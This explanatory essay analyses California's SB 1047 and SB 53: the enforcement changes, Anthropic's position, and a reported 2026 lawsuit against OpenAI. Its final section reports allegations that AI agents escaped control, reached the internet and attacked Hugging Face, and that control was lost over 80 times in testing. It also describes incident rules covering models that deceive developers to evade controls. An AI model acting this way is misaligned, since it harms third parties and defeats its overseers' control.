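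### How supporters of the bill received the letter

*California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reported that Wiener's team liked the "bulk" of Anthropic's proposals, but that Wiener was reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement. A researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that colleagues working on safety seemed to support the bill and were annoyed by Anthropic's letter. This is one anonymous person's impression, but Vox also reported deep disappointment among safety groups, which had expected Anthropic to welcome more oversight. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic of trying to gut the proposed regulator and compared its plan to banning the US Food and Drug Administration from requiring clinical trials.

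The LessWrong commentary describes suits over inadequate protocols as both the bill's main way of preventing catastrophes in advance and a way for the government to impose unjustified costs. It predicts that the bill would have done much less, good or bad, with all of Anthropic's changes.

Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in the bill, since it was one of the few companies the bill was likely to cover. It had taken $6 billion from Google and Amazon, and it belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. Its co-founder Jack Clark had told Vox in 2023 that corporate incentives were "horrendously warped, including ours". But strict rules might also have helped Anthropic, because it already had a protocol and the rules might have burdened its competitors more. It was also the only major AI company to offer support if the legislature amended the bill, while Google and Meta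 openly opposed it.

Anthropic's view has changed little since. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, Wiener's later AI bill, praising its disclosure requirements and contrasting them with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

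## What the August 2024 amendments changed and what they left

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 in mid-August 2024 with a long list of amendments, many of which Anthropic had requested in July. Nathan Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote that the new limit on penalties answered concerns about "premature enforcement". The table compares the California Legislature's July text with the enrolled text on the points most important to enforcement.

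| | July text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that could bring the compute-linked penalty | Any violation from 1 January 2026 | From the same date, only a violation that causes death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that is an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Condition for an injunction | The model has caused one of those harms, or is an imminent risk or threat to public safety | None stated |
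| Shutdown and deletion orders | Named, along with orders to modify the model | Not named, but a court could grant any other relief it thought appropriate |
| Perjury | A senior officer certifies compliance under penalty of perjury | The officer signs a statement of compliance, with no perjury clause |
| Care standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care, with four factors for courts to weigh |
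| Frontier Model Division | A new division reviews certifications, issues guidance and advises the Attorney General | No division; the Government Operations Agency issues guidance and binding rules for auditors |

Some of the amendments made the bill stricter. Annual outside audits would have started in 2026 instead of 2028. Developers would also have had to publish redacted copies of their protocols, while the July text only required them to send the protocols to the Frontier Model Division.

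The new care standard shifted the focus from the protocol's result to the developer's conduct, but the change was modest because reasonable assurance never meant certainty. A developer might follow a protocol as good as any in the industry and still have a model with a dangerous flaw that nobody could have foreseen. The state might have argued under the July text that the protocol never provided reasonable assurance. Under the enrolled text, it would have had to show that a reasonable developer would have done more.

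The amendments also removed the perjury clause, but Calvin wrote that the existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would still apply. An officer who lied to the Attorney General would therefore still have been taking a legal risk.

### Narrower penalties, broader injunctions

The amendments roughly swapped the conditions for the state's two main remedies. The July text limited injunctions to cases of harm or imminent danger, while the final bill applied that limit to civil penalties instead.

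Suppose a developer's protocol set aside only two days for biological-weapons testing. Under the enrolled text, the state could have asked a court to order longer tests, but it probably could not have sought the compute-linked civil penalty.

The August scheme makes more sense than the July scheme if the aim is to fix a bad protocol before anyone gets hurt, but it is a much weaker deterrent. An injunction against a developer that hadn't published its protocol would mostly order it to do what the law already required. The developer could ignore the duty until the state sued, then pay the state's legal fees and comply. It would risk punishment for contempt only if it defied the order.

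In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) pointed out that the Attorney General could still enforce the entire bill through injunctions before any harm had occurred. It considered this power much narrower than the July scheme but "still a vector for overreach".

Calvin replied for the sponsors that existing California law allows injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar is "high but reachable when truly necessary". On this view, the express limit in the July text was unnecessary because judges would apply a similar one anyway.

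In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court considered a county's request for a preliminary injunction under an ordinance that expressly provided for injunctions. It held that if the government shows it will probably win, the judge should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. Courts have since applied the rule to state statutes. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm. A company facing the withdrawal of its main product could probably show this, but one that only had to publish a document could not. The Attorney General might therefore have found it hard to get an order for a shutdown and fairly easy to get one for paperwork, which seems about right.

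### The penalty condition in five cases

The bill's final wording required "a violation that causes" harm. The July condition for injunctions referred to a *model* that had caused harm, which is easier to prove. For example, if a developer published its protocol a month late and a criminal then misused its model, the model would have helped cause the harm, but the late publication almost certainly wouldn't have.

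If a developer had never published its protocol and nothing had gone wrong, it would have violated SB 1047 but faced no compute-linked penalty, because nobody could seriously call a missing document an imminent threat to public safety. The state might have sued instead under California's unfair competition law, which can treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Even if a court had counted a hundred violations, the penalties would have totaled at most $250,000.

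The result is different if thieves copy a model's weights because the developer's security was poor. The penalty clause covered "theft or misappropriation of property", and a company's secret weights are probably its property. The clause did not require the property to belong to someone else, although it limited bodily harm to harm to "another human". Read literally, it could make a developer owe the state a penalty for failing to prevent the theft of its own weights. That makes some sense, since the security rules were there to protect the public from a stolen model. The developer would argue that the thieves caused the theft, but this argument would probably fail because negligence law often holds people responsible for crimes they had a duty to guard against. A developer that had reasonable security but lost its weights to unusually skilled spies would have broken no rule.

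The hardest case is a dangerous release that has not yet caused an incident. The bill banned release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but a risk can be unreasonable without being imminent. If a model creates a 1-in-500 chance each year of a $50 billion cyberattack, the expected damage is $100 million a year. Most people would call that risk unreasonable if cheap safeguards could prevent it, even though the attack will probably not happen this decade. The state would say that the danger began as soon as millions of people could use the model, while the developer would say that no attack was imminent.

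The clause required "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", which is grammatically ambiguous. "Imminent" might describe only the risk, in which case any threat would be enough. A court would more likely apply it to both words, because otherwise the limit would exclude almost nothing. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction on either reading.

At the other extreme, the clause set no minimum for property damage. Suppose a developer neglects a required safeguard and, as a result, its model deletes $3,000 worth of a customer's files. If training compute cost $200 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $20 million. A judge would surely have set the penalty far lower, and constitutional limits on excessive fines would probably have ruled out anything close to the maximum. The state would also have had to link the damage to the violation, which would have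 been difficult if the safeguard concerned biological weapons. Still, the lack of a minimum would have let the state penalize a careless developer after a small accident, without waiting for $500 million of damage.

In the last case, a catastrophe happens even though the developer took reasonable care. If the developer broke no rule, it would have owed no penalty, however many people died. Most of the safety duties required only reasonable care, but the ban on risky releases applied "if there is an unreasonable risk" and did not mention what the developer knew or could have known. The state might have argued that a careful developer had still broken the ban because its model turned out to be far more dangerous than the tests suggested, though a court would probably have judged the risk by what a careful developer could have discovered.

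### Further than Anthropic asked?

The legislature limited penalties more than Anthropic had proposed in July. Anthropic's proposal still allowed enforcement before any harm occurred if a developer had no safety protocol, ignored its protocol, or made materially false statements about it. The enrolled text allowed compute-linked penalties for these violations only if they caused harm or were an imminent threat.

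SB 1047 was especially weak on false statements. It banned false or misleading claims about a protocol only where they already violated competition law or another state law, and its separate penalty for breaches of that section covered only Labor Code violations. A company that lied about its tests without causing harm could have faced penalties only under existing law.

The legislature gave Anthropic less than it wanted on injunctions. Anthropic had wanted the state to stay out of judging whether a protocol was good enough until a catastrophe happened or was imminent. Under the amended bill, the state could still have asked a court to order improvements to a protocol that the developer had followed honestly but that fell below reasonable care. The result was a little perverse, since an honest company with a weak protocol could face a court order just as a company that was dishonest about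 a good protocol could, and neither would owe a compute-linked penalty before harm occurred.

### Reactions to the amended bill

Anthropic described the new version as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". In an August letter to Newsom, signed by chief executive Dario Amodei, the company said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. It expected compliance to be manageable for companies like itself. It also thought that linking a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol would encourage developers to write effective protocols.

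Anthropic's main remaining concern, besides injunctions, was audits. The Government Operations Agency could set binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care. Developers did not have to adopt an auditor's recommendations. But a published report criticizing a developer's care would have helped the Attorney General sue for an injunction, and the agency could have influenced what auditors looked for. Anthropic did not expect this to cause unnecessary enforcement, though it found the wording ambiguous. It also still objected to the customer checks required of cloud companies, the short deadline for reporting incidents and the breadth of the whistleblower rules.

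People who wanted a stronger bill had good reason to think the amendments weakened it. After August, the state could usually seek only a court order when it sued over an inadequate protocol, although the LessWrong commentary had described such suits as the bill's main means of prevention. Calvin said the narrower penalties still protected public safety, but he did not explain what would deter a developer from breaking a rule if it expected no harm to result.

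The amendments did not satisfy business opponents either. In its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), dated 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto. It called the requirements premature and warned that they would duplicate federal work and discourage start-ups from using open-source models. The letter did not discuss the changes to penalties or injunctions.

The Chamber's concern about start-ups was only partly justified. Under the August amendments, a company that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning someone else's model had no duties as a developer. A start-up could still have suffered if large companies had stopped releasing their models because they feared liability for modified copies.

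The Chamber also cited Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and Ro Khanna, both California Democrats in Congress. The cited statements date from 7 and 13 August, before Calvin's overview of the amendments, so they are poor evidence of what either member thought of the final penalty clause.

### What SB 53 kept

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report guided Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shortly before the final votes, calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

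The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts most of its duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework", which is roughly SB 1047's safety and security protocol under another name. The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that:

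- fails to publish or submit a required document;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own framework, unless it did so reasonably and in good faith;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Under SB 53, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The violation need not cause harm. If a developer spent $1 billion on training compute and failed to hand over its protocol, but no harm followed, the maximum penalty would have been $100 million under SB 1047's July text and zero under its enrolled text. Under SB 53, it is $1 million.

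SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. It lists topics the framework must address, such as how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities and protects unreleased weights, but sets no standard for any of them. A developer that promises two weeks of biological-weapons testing and does only one week could owe up to $1 million, while a developer that promises two days and does two days has complied. This could tempt companies to promise less, although they would have to publish the weaker promises and explain any material change to an existing framework.

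SB 53 is close to Anthropic's July 2024 proposal in its rules on publishing plans and being honest about them, but it omits the proposed liability for catastrophes that a poor protocol contributed to. Ordinary negligence law still applies, but SB 53 does not require courts to consider the quality of a developer's framework. Anthropic warned in its August letter that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak practices while facing only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval".

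According to the Assembly committee, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

SB 53 has two other gaps. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about their models and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. SB 53 also does not expressly authorize the Attorney General to seek an injunction, the remedy that SB 1047's final text had made easier to get, though employees can seek one under the whistleblower rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

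Other states have copied the general approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. That aim is sensible, but it differs from SB 1047's, which was to require developers to take reasonable care.

### The 2026 case against OpenAI

In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued a leading AI company over safety. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days.

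Bonta announced a formal investigation in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

The front page of the complaint cites the unfair competition law and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers or obstructs a whole community. It does not cite SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 penalizes similar conduct if the policies are part of the company's published framework. But the older laws let the state seek an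 injunction and abatement (an order to remove the danger) without relying on SB 53's narrower remedies.

The California Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. According to the complaint, the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. No court has yet tested these allegations.

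SB 53's reporting rules may not have required OpenAI to disclose many of these incidents. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident without injuries can qualify if the model deceives its developer to get around controls and materially increases catastrophic risk, or if a catastrophic risk has led to harm. Even then, the report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the developer usually has 15 days to file it.

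SB 1047 defined a safety incident more broadly, because a model acting on its own only had to raise the risk of critical harm. The developer would have had to report the incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Ziosi lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needs.
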